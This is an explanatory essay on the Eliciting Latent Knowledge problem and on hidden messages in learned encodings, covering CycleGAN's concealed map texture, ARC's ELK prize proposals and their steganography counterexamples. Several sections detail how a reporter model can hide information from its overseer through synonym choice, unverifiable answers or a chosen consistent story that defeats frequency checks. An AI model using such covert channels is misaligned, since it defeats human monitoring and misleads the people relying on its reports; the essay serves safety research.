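# How the ELK problem and note-taking motivate encoding a model's state without hidden messages

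## The ELK problem and the case for compressing a network's state into readable form

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, each producing numbers that feed the next. These intermediate numbers, called activations, make up the network's state. The state holds whatever the network has computed about its input so far, including information that may never reach the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, points out that activations carry rich information about a language model's computation, but to a human reader they are opaque lists of numbers.

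One way to make the state readable is to train a network to describe it in terms people understand, in enough detail that a second network can rebuild the original numbers from the description. If the second network succeeds, the description must contain the information. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that a person reading the description gets that information too. The motivation for this approach is a problem called Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows, including when people cannot check the answer.

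### A diamond, a vault and a camera

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, set out the ELK problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate by hand, so the owner trains a model called the predictor. The predictor takes in camera footage and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the forecast videos. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good, even if no person can understand the actions.

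This approach is weak because the ratings depend on the video. Some action sequences end with the diamond replaced by a convincing fake, or with a camera that still shows a calm room after the theft. The predicted videos for these sequences look as good as those in which the diamond is safe. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a system capable of complex plans might fool those too, and the owner would have to keep trying to outwit their own security system.

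Their alternative starts from what the predictor must already have computed. Suppose a robber is about to tamper with the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the picture will stay calm as a result. Its computation must account for the tampering somewhere, or the forecast would have been wrong. This knowledge is latent, meaning that it is in the predictor's state but not visible in the video. If the owner could ask "is the diamond still in the room?" and get an answer drawn from that state, they could reject the bad plan without understanding how the theft worked.

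Saying that a predictor "knows" something is imprecise, and Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition. The main sign they look for is a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact and improves the forecasts by doing so. They also keep to questions whose answers would be plain to anyone who saw what happened, such as whether the diamond has left the room. They set aside questions like whether an object assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry.

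### Why two different reporters earn the same score

To get answers, the owner attaches another model to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's state and answers questions in human terms. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough that people watching the video can confidently label what happened. The owner hopes that a reporter that answers well in these cases will still answer well when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

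Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified predictor that uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that can be used to calculate how likely each variable's values are given some evidence. People reason with a different net. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what occupies it, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

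One possible reporter, the direct translator, goes through the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond and fills in the person's variable to match. Another, the human simulator, ignores all of that. It takes only the video and the action sequence and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Training compares the reporter's answers with the labels people supplied, so the scores come out like this:

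| Situation | In the predictor's state | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond untouched | present | present | present | present |
| Training: clumsy theft | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| Training: theft the labeller missed | gone | present | gone, scored as wrong | present, scored as right |
| Use: skilled tampering | gone | no reliable label | gone | present |

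As long as the labellers make no mistakes, the two reporters give the same answer on every training example and have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so nothing in the data distinguishes them. Their answers differ only in the last row, where the owner most needs the truth and has no label to train on. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator gets a higher loss for disagreeing.

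That leaves open which of the two a real training run would produce. Christiano and colleagues at first thought it plausible that translation would be the more natural solution, because the predictor already understands the scene. They then tried richer training data and penalties meant to favour the translator, and found a counterexample to each. They remained fairly hopeful, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that some solution works however the predictor reasons internally.

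Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the informal argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe a training environment as a causal graph that includes the agent's decisions and reward, and they call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. They call the human simulator the evaluation simulator, because the judge need not be a person. They prove that if the judge's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally is the simulator. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. For example, a model trained to say whether code is correct may learn to predict an engineer's opinion instead, even if all the engineer's training labels are right.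 This becomes visible only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to catch.

The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often the bad outcome would occur. The proof also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the mismatch between human and machine concepts that ARC saw as a central difficulty. Most importantly here, the theorem covers only feedback that depends solely on how the agent behaves. Christiano and colleagues had come to a similar view, that telling the reporters apart seems to require information beyond their answers, and the predictor's state is an obvious place to look for it.

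There is some evidence that real models hold knowledge they do not express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and other work in which researchers recovered information about truth from directions in a model's activations, without labelled examples. Extracting such knowledge reliably is harder. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 models that said the opposite of what they believed, using the models' written reasoning to check those beliefs. They then tested four lie detectors. Three used activations or output probabilities, and these did much worse on the 13 models than on models that had merely been prompted to lie. The fourth, a judge that read the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5),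 but partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that show up in writing. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes a predictor that must put its hidden variables into explicit sentences, also acknowledges that ELK is not fully resolved.

### Question-answering as a form of compression

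Hoagy Cunningham connects ELK with compression in *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, a research plan he developed with a grant from the Long Term Future Fund. He starts from two existing ways of finding out what is in a network, each with a fault the other lacks.

The reporter answers questions in a form anyone can read, but it is hard to be sure its answers include the network's latent knowledge, for the reasons in the table above. Later work has run into the same limit. Several research groups have trained language models to answer questions about activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that such training works only on data where researchers can establish what the activations encode. On other data, they have to trust that the training carries over.

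An autoencoder has the opposite character. It is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an input into a code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code alone. The code is a bottleneck, a narrow passage through which all the information must go, so the encoder cannot just copy everything across. If h is the input (here, a network's activations), e the encoder and d the decoder, training reduces the reconstruction loss

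L = average of ‖h − d(e(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. No person has to label anything, because the original is its own answer key. An encoder that leaves out something important pays for it in a worse reconstruction. The code, though, is usually just another list of numbers, no easier to read than the first.

Cunningham asks whether question-answering could be a form of autoencoder. The reporter's answers would be the code, and a decoder would have to rebuild the predictor's state from them. He argues that the need to compress should then produce a direct translator. He does not spell out this step, but a simple version of the vault example can illustrate it. Suppose the predictor has two equally common states that forecast the same video. In h₁ the diamond is on its pedestal, and in h₂ a thief has swapped it for a fake. A human simulator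 gives the same answers for both states, because the video and the innocent-looking actions are the same, so the decoder receives the same code. The decoder's best guess is then the midpoint between the two states, which leaves a squared error of ¼‖h₁ − h₂‖² every time. A direct translator answers "yes" for one state and "no" for the other, so the decoder can tell them apart and the error falls to zero.

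This is attractive because nobody had to know about the theft. The labels in ELK fail where people no longer understand what is happening, whereas the reconstruction loss is available for every state the predictor can enter. But if the swap changes only a small part of the state, reporting it reduces the error only slightly, and a narrow code may instead describe something that takes up more of the state but matters less, such as the texture of the walls. The questions also have to include one whose answer differs between the two states.

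### The same pressure rewards a private code

Suppose the answers are sentences. The encoder writes "The diamond is on the pedestal" for h₁ and "On the pedestal is the diamond" for h₂. A decoder trained alongside it can learn that the second word order means the diamond is fake. The reconstruction is then perfect and the loss is zero, but the owner reads both sentences as the same reassurance and doesn't learn about the fake.

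The same problem can arise with any encoder and decoder that work well together. If we scramble the encoder's texts by a fixed rule and have the decoder undo the rule first, the reconstructions and the loss stay the same, but the texts may now be nonsense or false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose system passes activations through ordinary prose, say that nothing in their objective forces the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Training on reconstruction therefore cannot distinguish translation from a cipher, just as training on labels cannot distinguish translation from simulation.

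Cunningham proposes to fix how the language is used in situations where researchers are confident about what the network must be representing. They write down a preferred representation of those parts of the state, and training penalises the encoder for departing from it. Cunningham would use only cases where the known answer does not favour the human simulator. He hopes the encoder will use the language the same way in cases nobody has labelled, as a person who has learned the word "stolen" from simple burglaries can apply it to an ingenious one.

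This gives the code an ordinary meaning but does not remove other information from it. People can specify answers for only a few facts, while the state contains many more details, and each one that gets through the bottleneck lowers the reconstruction loss. The encoder can pass a useful detail to the decoder by slightly varying how it expresses a known fact, which adds little to the penalty. Cunningham expects the known information to follow the preferred form while other important information is "snuck in wherever possible", and his toy experiments with binary strings matched this expectation. Some of this extra information may have no human wording. Christiano and colleagues worry about a predictor that models the world as atoms while its owner thinks in solid objects, or, more likely in their view, one whose concepts match nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction. Cunningham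 accepts that much of the "translation" compression produces will be unreadable. He plans to train several autoencoders and keep only what they encode in the same way, because he expects their encodings to match on ordinary meaning and differ in the extra information each one adds.

People do something similar when they keep notes for themselves. A shopkeeper lists the day's customers and underlines the ones who owe money. The list is accurate and in plain English, but an assistant who reads it learns only who came in, not who owes money. In an earlier post, *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, Cunningham described an agent that has to pass its state through written notes as it plans. He expected the notes to use words partly in their ordinary sense and partly in a private one, because the agent is the only reader that has to act on them and it gains from both uses.

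A hidden message is information in a readable code that the decoder can use but that the code's ordinary meaning does not convey. Hiding information this way is called steganography. If two texts mean the same thing to a person reading them at face value, but the decoder rebuilds different states from them, then something other than their ordinary meaning carries the difference. A fact the encoder leaves out is an omission rather than a hidden message, because the decoder doesn't get it either. Hidden messages can arise without any intent to deceive, because training keeps whatever lowers the loss. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a post about models that write out their reasoning step by step, makes the same point about hidden encodings in that setting, which require neither an intent to conceal nor any idea of what a reader will think.

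Recent evidence suggests that the pressure toward hidden messages can be considerable in practice. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports tests in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. Encoders and decoders trained together by standard methods consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on wording that was false.

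## An image translator that hid a photograph in a map

A clear case of a private code appeared in 2017 in a network that converted aerial photographs into street maps. The example is easy to follow because anyone can see what is missing from the map.

### Two translators and a round trip

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched examples. Earlier systems usually learned from pairs, such as a photograph of a street and a map of the same street. Pairs are expensive to collect, and for some tasks, such as turning horses into zebras, they do not exist. CycleGAN needs only a set of photographs and a set of maps, without being told which ones match.

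It trains two translators together. F turns a photograph x into a map, and G turns a map y into a photograph. Two other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real images from generated ones, one for maps and one for photographs. Each translator's loss falls when the matching discriminator classifies its output as real.

Realism alone does not make a translation. F could produce a convincing map of the wrong town for every photograph and still get past the discriminator. Zhu and colleagues therefore borrowed a check that human translators use, which is to translate the text back and compare it with the original. Their cycle-consistency loss applies the check in both directions:

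L_cyc = average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixel values. In training they gave this loss ten times the weight of the realism losses. They also point out that the whole arrangement amounts to two autoencoders. In one of them the photograph is the input and the map is the code, with a discriminator pushing the code to look like a map. The map is thus the readable description, and the round trip is supposed to make F preserve the photograph's content in it.

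### Dots on a roof

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a photograph that was not in the training data. The restored photograph was nearly identical to the original. It exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as solid grey. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other sets of images.

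The dots could not have come from the visible map. Many different photographs match the same street map, so a decoder using only the streets and blocks would have to guess details such as the colour of the roofs or the position of the trees. To look for the missing information, Chu and colleagues exaggerated the contrast within each small patch of the map. This revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked empty, which was absent from a real map processed in the same way.

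A colour image has plenty of room for such a texture. At 256 by 256 pixels, the size Zhu and colleagues used, it contains 196,608 brightness values. If F could either raise each value by one level out of 256 or leave it alone, and G could detect every choice, the changes would carry about 24 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph of that size. This is the upper limit for that scheme, not a measurement of what CycleGAN did.

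To find out where in the signal the information lay, Chu and colleagues damaged the map on purpose. They added random noise z and measured how much the restored photograph changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖.

Noise that varied from pixel to pixel raised V almost to its maximum at a strength of 3/256, or three brightness levels, which is too little to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also ruined the restored photograph. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels shifted together, had very little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint variations between neighbouring pixels, whereas the parts of a map that people read are mostly broad areas of colour.

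In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, in two different places, and recorded how each edit changed the map. Each tree changed the map far beyond the tree's own position. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws, so the hidden signals were roughly additive within one picture. Applying the same change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, which suggests that the code had no fixed pattern for each kind of object, such as a tree or a skylight.

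### Almost any map can decode to a chosen photograph

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people cannot see the change, but in a way that drastically changes a network's output. Most work on them had concerned classifiers, which can be made to mislabel a picture this way. Chu and colleagues looked for the equivalent in G. They picked a target photograph x* and an arbitrary starting map, then adjusted the map's pixels step by step to reduce

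‖G(y) − x*‖.

Adding a faint signal to virtually any starting map was enough to make G produce the target photograph, and the altered map looked the same as the original. In the paper's illustration, two quite different maps both decode to the same photograph.

On this view, CycleGAN's own training is a search for adversarial maps. F lowers its loss by producing maps that make G return the right photograph, and faint perturbations do this well. Unlike an ordinary attack, this also lowers G's loss, because both networks share the round-trip loss. Chu and colleagues found that the perturbation needed to steer G became smaller as training went on, and they took this as a sign that the two networks were cooperating.

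Only the discriminators checked how the maps looked, and they were poorly suited to catching this. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) observe in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that a discriminator is never given a real and a generated image of the same content, so it has to learn what maps look like in general.

### Hiding without intent

Newspapers reported the case as a story about a machine that cheats. The academic setting also encouraged this reading, since Chu and Zhmoginov presented the work at a workshop called "Machine Deception". The opinion site UnHerd (2019) rightly objected that the network had found its workaround by trial and error, without sneakiness or conscious calculation. It also quoted Devin Coldewey of TechCrunch, who thought the machine had used the trick because it was not smart enough to do the real job. That explanation is doubtful, because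 even a much more intelligent network could not recover the dots from a plain grey block.

The training procedure explains the result without assuming any intent to hide information. Early in training, F's maps are likely to contain small accidental variations that depend on the photograph. If G uses one of these to restore a roof slightly better, the loss falls, and the next training step strengthens both the variation and G's use of it. The discriminator penalises variations that make the map look unrealistic, so the ones that remain are faint.

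Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include this case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of examples of AI systems that met their objectives as written but not as intended. Many of the examples come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They cite CycleGAN, which they class as supervised learning, as evidence that the problem can occur in any system that maximises an objective.

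A map cannot hold a whole photograph, so a faithful translation was impossible in that case. But Bashkirova and colleagues also found hidden signals when they translated images of one computer-generated actor into images of another, where each picture has a proper counterpart. A hidden code can evidently be easier to learn than a faithful translation, even when one exists.

### What a hidden encoding costs the reader

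A person who checks the map misses information that the decoder uses. The roof is a mild example, because nobody expects a street map to show dots. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report a worse one from biology in *Focus on Content not Noise*. They used CycleGAN to turn masks, which are drawings of where cell nuclei should be, into artificial microscope images. A biologist would have counted one nucleus in one of these images, yet the second network restored the full mask from it, with all its nuclei, almost perfectly.

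Edits to the visible content may also fail to change what the decoder produces. If G takes its information from the faint texture, recolouring a park on the map may not change the restored photograph. Chu and colleagues did not test such edits, but their results suggest this, since smooth changes to the map barely affected the photograph and two different maps could yield the same one. A cruder edit might erase the texture along with the park, and the photograph would then change because the texture was lost. This matters to anyone who hopes to steer a network by rewriting its description, or to test whether the network depends on what the description says.

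A good reconstruction score does not mean the translation is accurate. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn frames from a driving game into maps that label each region as road, car, building and so on. In one frame the system labelled a car as part building and part tree, then restored the car perfectly. Anyone judging the labels by the restored frame would have thought them excellent. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, also found that hidden signals made reconstruction so easy that their system was largely prevented from learning to label street scenes.

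Bashkirova and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much a reconstruction depends on the hidden signal. They replaced every colour in the generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use, which removes faint variations, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. They call this measure "reconstruction honesty", although a higher number means more dependence on hidden information and an ideal system would score zero.

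### What later image translators did about it

The round-trip loss is still in use, for instance in *CycleDiff* (2025), which builds on newer image-generating methods called diffusion models. Most remedies keep the loss and try to damage the hidden signal on its way to the decoder. Bashkirova and colleagues added faint random noise to the map before the return trip during training, so that the translators could not rely on tiny variations. As an alternative, they added another discriminator that sees the original and the restored photograph in random order and has to guess which is the fake. Both helped, though neither brought the measure to zero:

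| Training method | Rise in error after colour replacement, aerial photographs | Rise in error after colour replacement, driving game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CycleGAN | 21.8 | 27.4 |
| Noise added to the map | 12.3 | 9.2 |
| Guessing discriminator | 7.5 | 11.4 |

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt also used noise, and their system's score for labelling street scenes rose by 5.7 percentage points. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) instead placed an image-denoising network between the two translators.

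Utz and colleagues compared these approaches with a filter that deletes the finest half of the image's detail before the return trip. They trained a separate nucleus detector on the artificial images and tested it on real ones. On the more varied of their two datasets, under the stricter matching rule, the share of its detections that were correct rose from 49.9 percent with standard CycleGAN to 85.6 percent with the filter. The noise-removing network left some hidden information in place, and added noise made training unstable. Even with the filter, the generated images did not fully match the original masks. But the restored masks now matched the images instead of drawing on a hidden message, so anyone could detect what an image had left out by comparing its restored mask with the original.

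This success depended on knowing where to look. A filter can separate the hidden signal from the picture because the signal is finer and fainter than the content people care about. Prose can't be filtered this way, because a word chosen over its synonym to carry a hidden signal is as visible as any other word.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the extra information a separate channel. The system estimates which features of an image have no counterpart in the target kind of image, such as place names when a map is translated into a satellite photograph. It sends these features directly to the decoder and adds noise to the translated image to destroy anything hidden there. Researchers can then inspect the separate channel. In tests, the system picked out place names, highways and tumours without any labels for them, and it made the translators less likely to invent such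 features. On brain scans of healthy people, it falsely showed 1.1 pixels per ten thousand as tumour, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN.

The separation was rough. In the version Wu and colleagues adopted, the channel covered 81 percent of the place-name area on French maps, but only about a quarter of what it marked was place names. They also had to penalise use of the channel, because otherwise the system could send everything through it, including what the translated image could have shown, and the translations became much less realistic.

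## The ELK prize proposals and the hidden-message objection

In January and February 2022, ARC ran a public contest for solutions to ELK. The most common kind of winning entry resembled Cunningham's autoencoder of answers, because it rewarded a reporter for giving answers that another AI could use. To judge these entries, ARC had to work out how ordinary sentences could carry a private code. The argument was theoretical, so its counterexamples show how a training method could fail, but not how often it would.

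### What it took to win

ARC studies ELK as a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a world in which that training would produce a bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues explain that this world only has to be possible, not likely, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons.

The contest let outsiders play the builder. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), an entry qualified if it survived every counterexample ARC had published so far, so a breaker would need a new assumption to defeat it. Qualifying entries earned $5,000, and an especially promising new idea could earn up to $50,000. The published assumptions were already demanding. The predictor's model of the world could be arbitrarily larger than a person's, and translating between the two could take arbitrarily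 much computation, while simulating the person took little. Some tampering could leave no trace that anyone could later discover.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people and that ARC paid $70,000 to eight of them. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. None of the winners had solved the problem, and ARC published a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

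The awards show how seriously ARC took each objection. An entry that failed under an assumption ARC considered almost always true got at most an honourable mention, while one that failed only under a further pessimistic assumption about the world could win a prize. Objections involving hidden messages were raised against both kinds of entry.

### From varied answers to useful answers

Only a direct translator answers differently for two situations that produce the same video. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state.

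ARC already had a counterexample. A reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, the arbitrary number from which a program generates random-looking choices. The reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then uses the seed to pick one. Its answers now vary with the state, but they are no more accurate than before.

A natural next step is to reward answers for being useful instead of merely varied. An auxiliary model receives the reporter's answers and has to do something with them, and the reporter's score depends on how well it does. In the most common version the auxiliary model guesses the predictor's activations. If h is the predictor's state, r the reporter and d the auxiliary model, training reduces

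error on human-labelled questions + average of ‖h − d(r(h))‖².

The second term is an autoencoder's reconstruction loss, with the reporter as encoder and its answers as the code. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* (2026) have much the same structure, with a passage of text in place of the answers. Other entrants had the auxiliary model predict future observations, or attack or defend the vault's sensors. Some gave the auxiliary model only a few answers, and others let it query the reporter without limit.

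ARC lists sixteen winning individuals or teams under this strategy, more than under all the others combined. The strategy is most appealing when the auxiliary model has limited computing power. A reporter that uses the state as a random seed may technically pass on information about it, but recovering that information could require undoing a complicated scramble. A direct translator's answers would be much easier to use.

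The auxiliary model has to be an AI for this to work. If answers were rewarded for helping a person predict the rest of the video, the reward would favour the human simulator, because its answers describe a world that works the way the person expects. The person will predict the video well from such a description even if it is false.

### Twenty synonyms and a million messages

ARC's first counterexample is that the reporter could pass information to the auxiliary model through phrasing and syntax, without changing what an answer means. A small calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a report on the vault has 20 places where either of two words would do, such as "gem" or "stone", and "starts" or "begins". Each choice can carry one bit, the amount of information in a yes or no. Together they carry 20 bits, which allows

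2²⁰ = 1,048,576

different texts. To the owner, all of them give the same report. To a decoder that has learned the convention, each can stand for a different message.

The reporter could improve a reconstruction with 20 bits by using each word choice to signal whether one of 20 important activations is above or below its average. If those activations are independent and follow a bell curve, knowing which side of its average each one is on removes about 64 percent of the squared error in guessing their values. The report would still be true, and the owner would learn nothing about those activations.

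The reporter can also hide information in the answers themselves. On many questions, the reporter knows the truth but a person is unsure, so nobody can mark its answers wrong and it can use them as arbitrary symbols for something else. ARC points out that arbitrary answers can carry more information than direct translation unless the true answers already have maximum entropy, which is the average number of bits an answer carries. Suppose the vault's back door is locked on 99 nights out of 100. A truthful answer to "is the back door locked?" carries only 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always yes. An answer used as a symbol can be yes half the time and carry a full bit, about twelve times as much.

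Neither trick requires much computation, since any fixed convention will do. ARC considered these channels "essentially always available" and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that the channels could defeat. It grouped Cunningham's entry, in which an agent writes notes for itself, with the other auxiliary-AI proposals. Cunningham accepted this label in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts* and agreed that hidden information was his proposal's biggest flaw.

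### What survives standard wording

Entrants proposed two main remedies. One was to limit information unrelated to meaning, either by removing it from the answers or by asking only questions with few possible answers. The other was to require the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another, so that it could not make up each one separately.

Stripping works well against messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. If a program replaces every "stone" with "gem" and every "begins" with "starts" before the auxiliary model reads the report, all 1,048,576 versions become the same text, and the 20 hidden bits disappear. Restricting answers to "yes" or "no" has a similar effect, because it leaves no phrasing to vary.

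But suppose the report must also answer 20 yes-or-no questions about things the camera doesn't show, such as whether the back door is locked or whether there is a coat in the office. If the owner can't check any of the answers and any combination of them is believable, the reporter can again hide 20 bits, even in standard wording. Rewording can't remove them, because "locked" and "unlocked" mean different things. A program that treated the two words as interchangeable would also destroy the information in an honest report.

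This code would also pass a test that paraphrases the report and checks whether the auxiliary model can still rebuild the state. A good paraphrase preserves every statement about doors and coats, so it preserves the message. The test can detect information in the wording, but it can't check whether the statements are true or whether the decoder takes them in their ordinary sense.

Requiring the answers to be consistent addresses part of this problem. If the back door is locked, nobody without a key should walk in through it, so the answers to those two questions constrain each other. If the 20 questions form ten such pairs, where one answer in each pair determines the other, the reporter has ten free choices and can send one of 1,024 messages instead of one of about a million. In general, if the constraints leave N believable combinations of answers, the reporter can send at most log₂ N bits.

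The main attraction of the constraints was that they also make cheating harder to compute. Christiano and colleagues had considered checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many different inputs at once. They compared this with a result from the theory of computation: a checker with limited computing power can verify far more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. This works because neither prover knows what the other was asked, as when police interview suspects in separate rooms. With enough cross-checks, telling the truth might be the easiest way for the reporter to keep its answers consistent.

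They did not think this settled the matter. They suspected that some consistent false story always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. Finding one might also take little computation, since the checks depend mainly on how people see the world. In their example, the person's model has size N and the predictor's is a trillion times larger. A dishonest reporter could use an intermediate model of size 2N to find the person's mistakes, then adjust its answers to hide the signs of those mistakes. This would take far less computation than translating the whole predictor. They called their own argument "very far from watertight" and allowed that some check might favour honesty.

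### Hiding a message in the choice of world

ARC's harder counterexample defeats both remedies. The reporter picks a complete, consistent account of what might be happening, from among those a person would find possible after watching the video, instead of making up answers one at a time. Its choice of account encodes the message.

Suppose the video shows a calm room and an empty guard's chair. A person who knows the building can think of four explanations. The reporter and the auxiliary model share a code, and the reporter looks up its explanation using bits that describe some other part of the predictor's state:

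| What the reporter says about the guard | Probability a person would give it | Bits that select it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a break | 1/2 | 0 |
| On patrol | 1/4 | 10 |
| At home, ill | 1/8 | 110 |
| Faking the camera picture during a theft | 1/8 | 111 |

If the bits to be sent begin with 10, the reporter says the guard is on patrol. The auxiliary model reads this, looks up the same row and recovers 10. The message length averages 1.75 bits. If the bits behave like coin flips, each explanation appears as often as a person would expect, so an inspector reading a thousand reports would find nothing odd about their frequencies. The reporter can also answer follow-up questions consistently, because it has chosen a whole situation to describe.

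In the last row, the reporter announces a theft whenever the bits are 111, whether or not a theft is taking place. During a real theft, seven reports out of eight give an innocent explanation. ARC makes the general point that the model can also transmit information through its choice of whether to report tampering, even though tampering is what the owner most wanted to know about.

ARC's simplest example is a reporter that makes up events on the dark side of the moon, where nothing it says could conflict with its other answers. This is easy to prevent by not asking questions unrelated to the task. But ARC argues that wherever tampering is plausible, the video necessarily leaves many facts undetermined, and these facts can look like natural parts of the scene.

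The harder code is much more difficult for the reporter to use than synonyms. In a realistic scene, the reporter has to sample from everything a person would consider possible, rather than look up four rows in a table. It also has to keep all the details consistent and ensure that the auxiliary model can reverse the process. ARC acknowledged that this may be intractable in general and based its counterexample on cases where it is feasible. ARC considered this a substantive extra assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

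The table also shows why looking for unusual text is a weak defence. Classical methods for detecting steganography compare suspicious messages with a known distribution of innocent ones, and in the table the two match. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that no such reference distribution is available for the reasoning of language models. It defines steganography by the gap in usable information between those who can decode a message and those who can't, which an observer can infer from how each group acts. If an auxiliary model could rebuild the guard's state far better than a person could from the same sentence, that would be a sign of such a gap.

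### Routing the predictor through human concepts

In most auxiliary-AI proposals, the predictor runs without interference and another model examines the answers afterwards. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, in *ELK contest submission*, instead put the answers in the middle of the predictor. The first half of their system takes in observations and answers questions about them. The second half queries the first half and must predict the rest of the video from the answers alone. They called this routing understanding through the human ontology, meaning the set of concepts people use to describe the world.

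As with Cunningham's autoencoder, a human simulator would discard too much when a good forecast depends on something the predictor represents but people don't understand. Truthful answers would keep at least the part that human concepts can express. This approach works only if the training data includes such situations. It also assumes that direct translation preserves what the forecast needs, which might not be true if the predictor relies on concepts people lack.

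The proposal included a list of ways it could fail. The first half might hide information in the answers in a form people can't understand. Or the second half might ask something like "what was the input?", recover the original observations and do all the real reasoning itself, while the first half remained a human simulator. To prevent this, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested penalising long or high-entropy answers. They also suggested penalising questions and answers that don't look human, using a discriminator like the ones that failed to detect CycleGAN's hidden texture.

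An entropy penalty adds a cost for each bit the answers carry on average. With λ as the weight of the penalty, training reduces

prediction error + error on labelled questions + λ × entropy of the answers.

The penalty works against synonyms. It penalises a reporter for 20 bits if it varies 20 words freely, and for none if it always uses the standard words. It also helps with the back door, where truthful answers have an entropy of 0.08 bits and arbitrary ones can have a full bit. The penalty therefore favours the truth unless the hidden message improves the forecast enough to outweigh the extra penalty.

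A commenter doubted that steganography in such a system would have a simple solution. The reply defended the penalty only as a response to the simple counterexample, and stated the assumption that hidden messages have higher entropy than true answers. It conceded that the penalty does not handle the general case and cited ARC's harder counterexample.

The assumption fails in the guard example. Suppose the person's probabilities are accurate, so the guard is on a break half the time, on patrol a quarter of the time, and so on. A truthful report and the code then both have an entropy of 1.75 bits, so they incur the same penalty. But a truthful report uses those bits to describe the guard, while the code can use them for whatever most improves the forecast.

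A strong penalty also discourages honest reports of rare events. If thefts occur on one night in a hundred, always answering "the diamond is safe" has zero entropy, while reporting the thefts has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If a theft barely affects the forecast and no human label covers it, the system scores better by not reporting it. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar acknowledged a related problem, that restricting the answers could make the system worse at prediction. They hoped a high-level summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, would often be enough.

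ARC also considered a proposal to let the predictor delegate part of its work to a second AI. The reporter would translate the predictor's state into human terms, the second AI would reason about the situation in those terms, and the predictor would use the result. Honest translation might then save the predictor at least as much computation as the translation uses.

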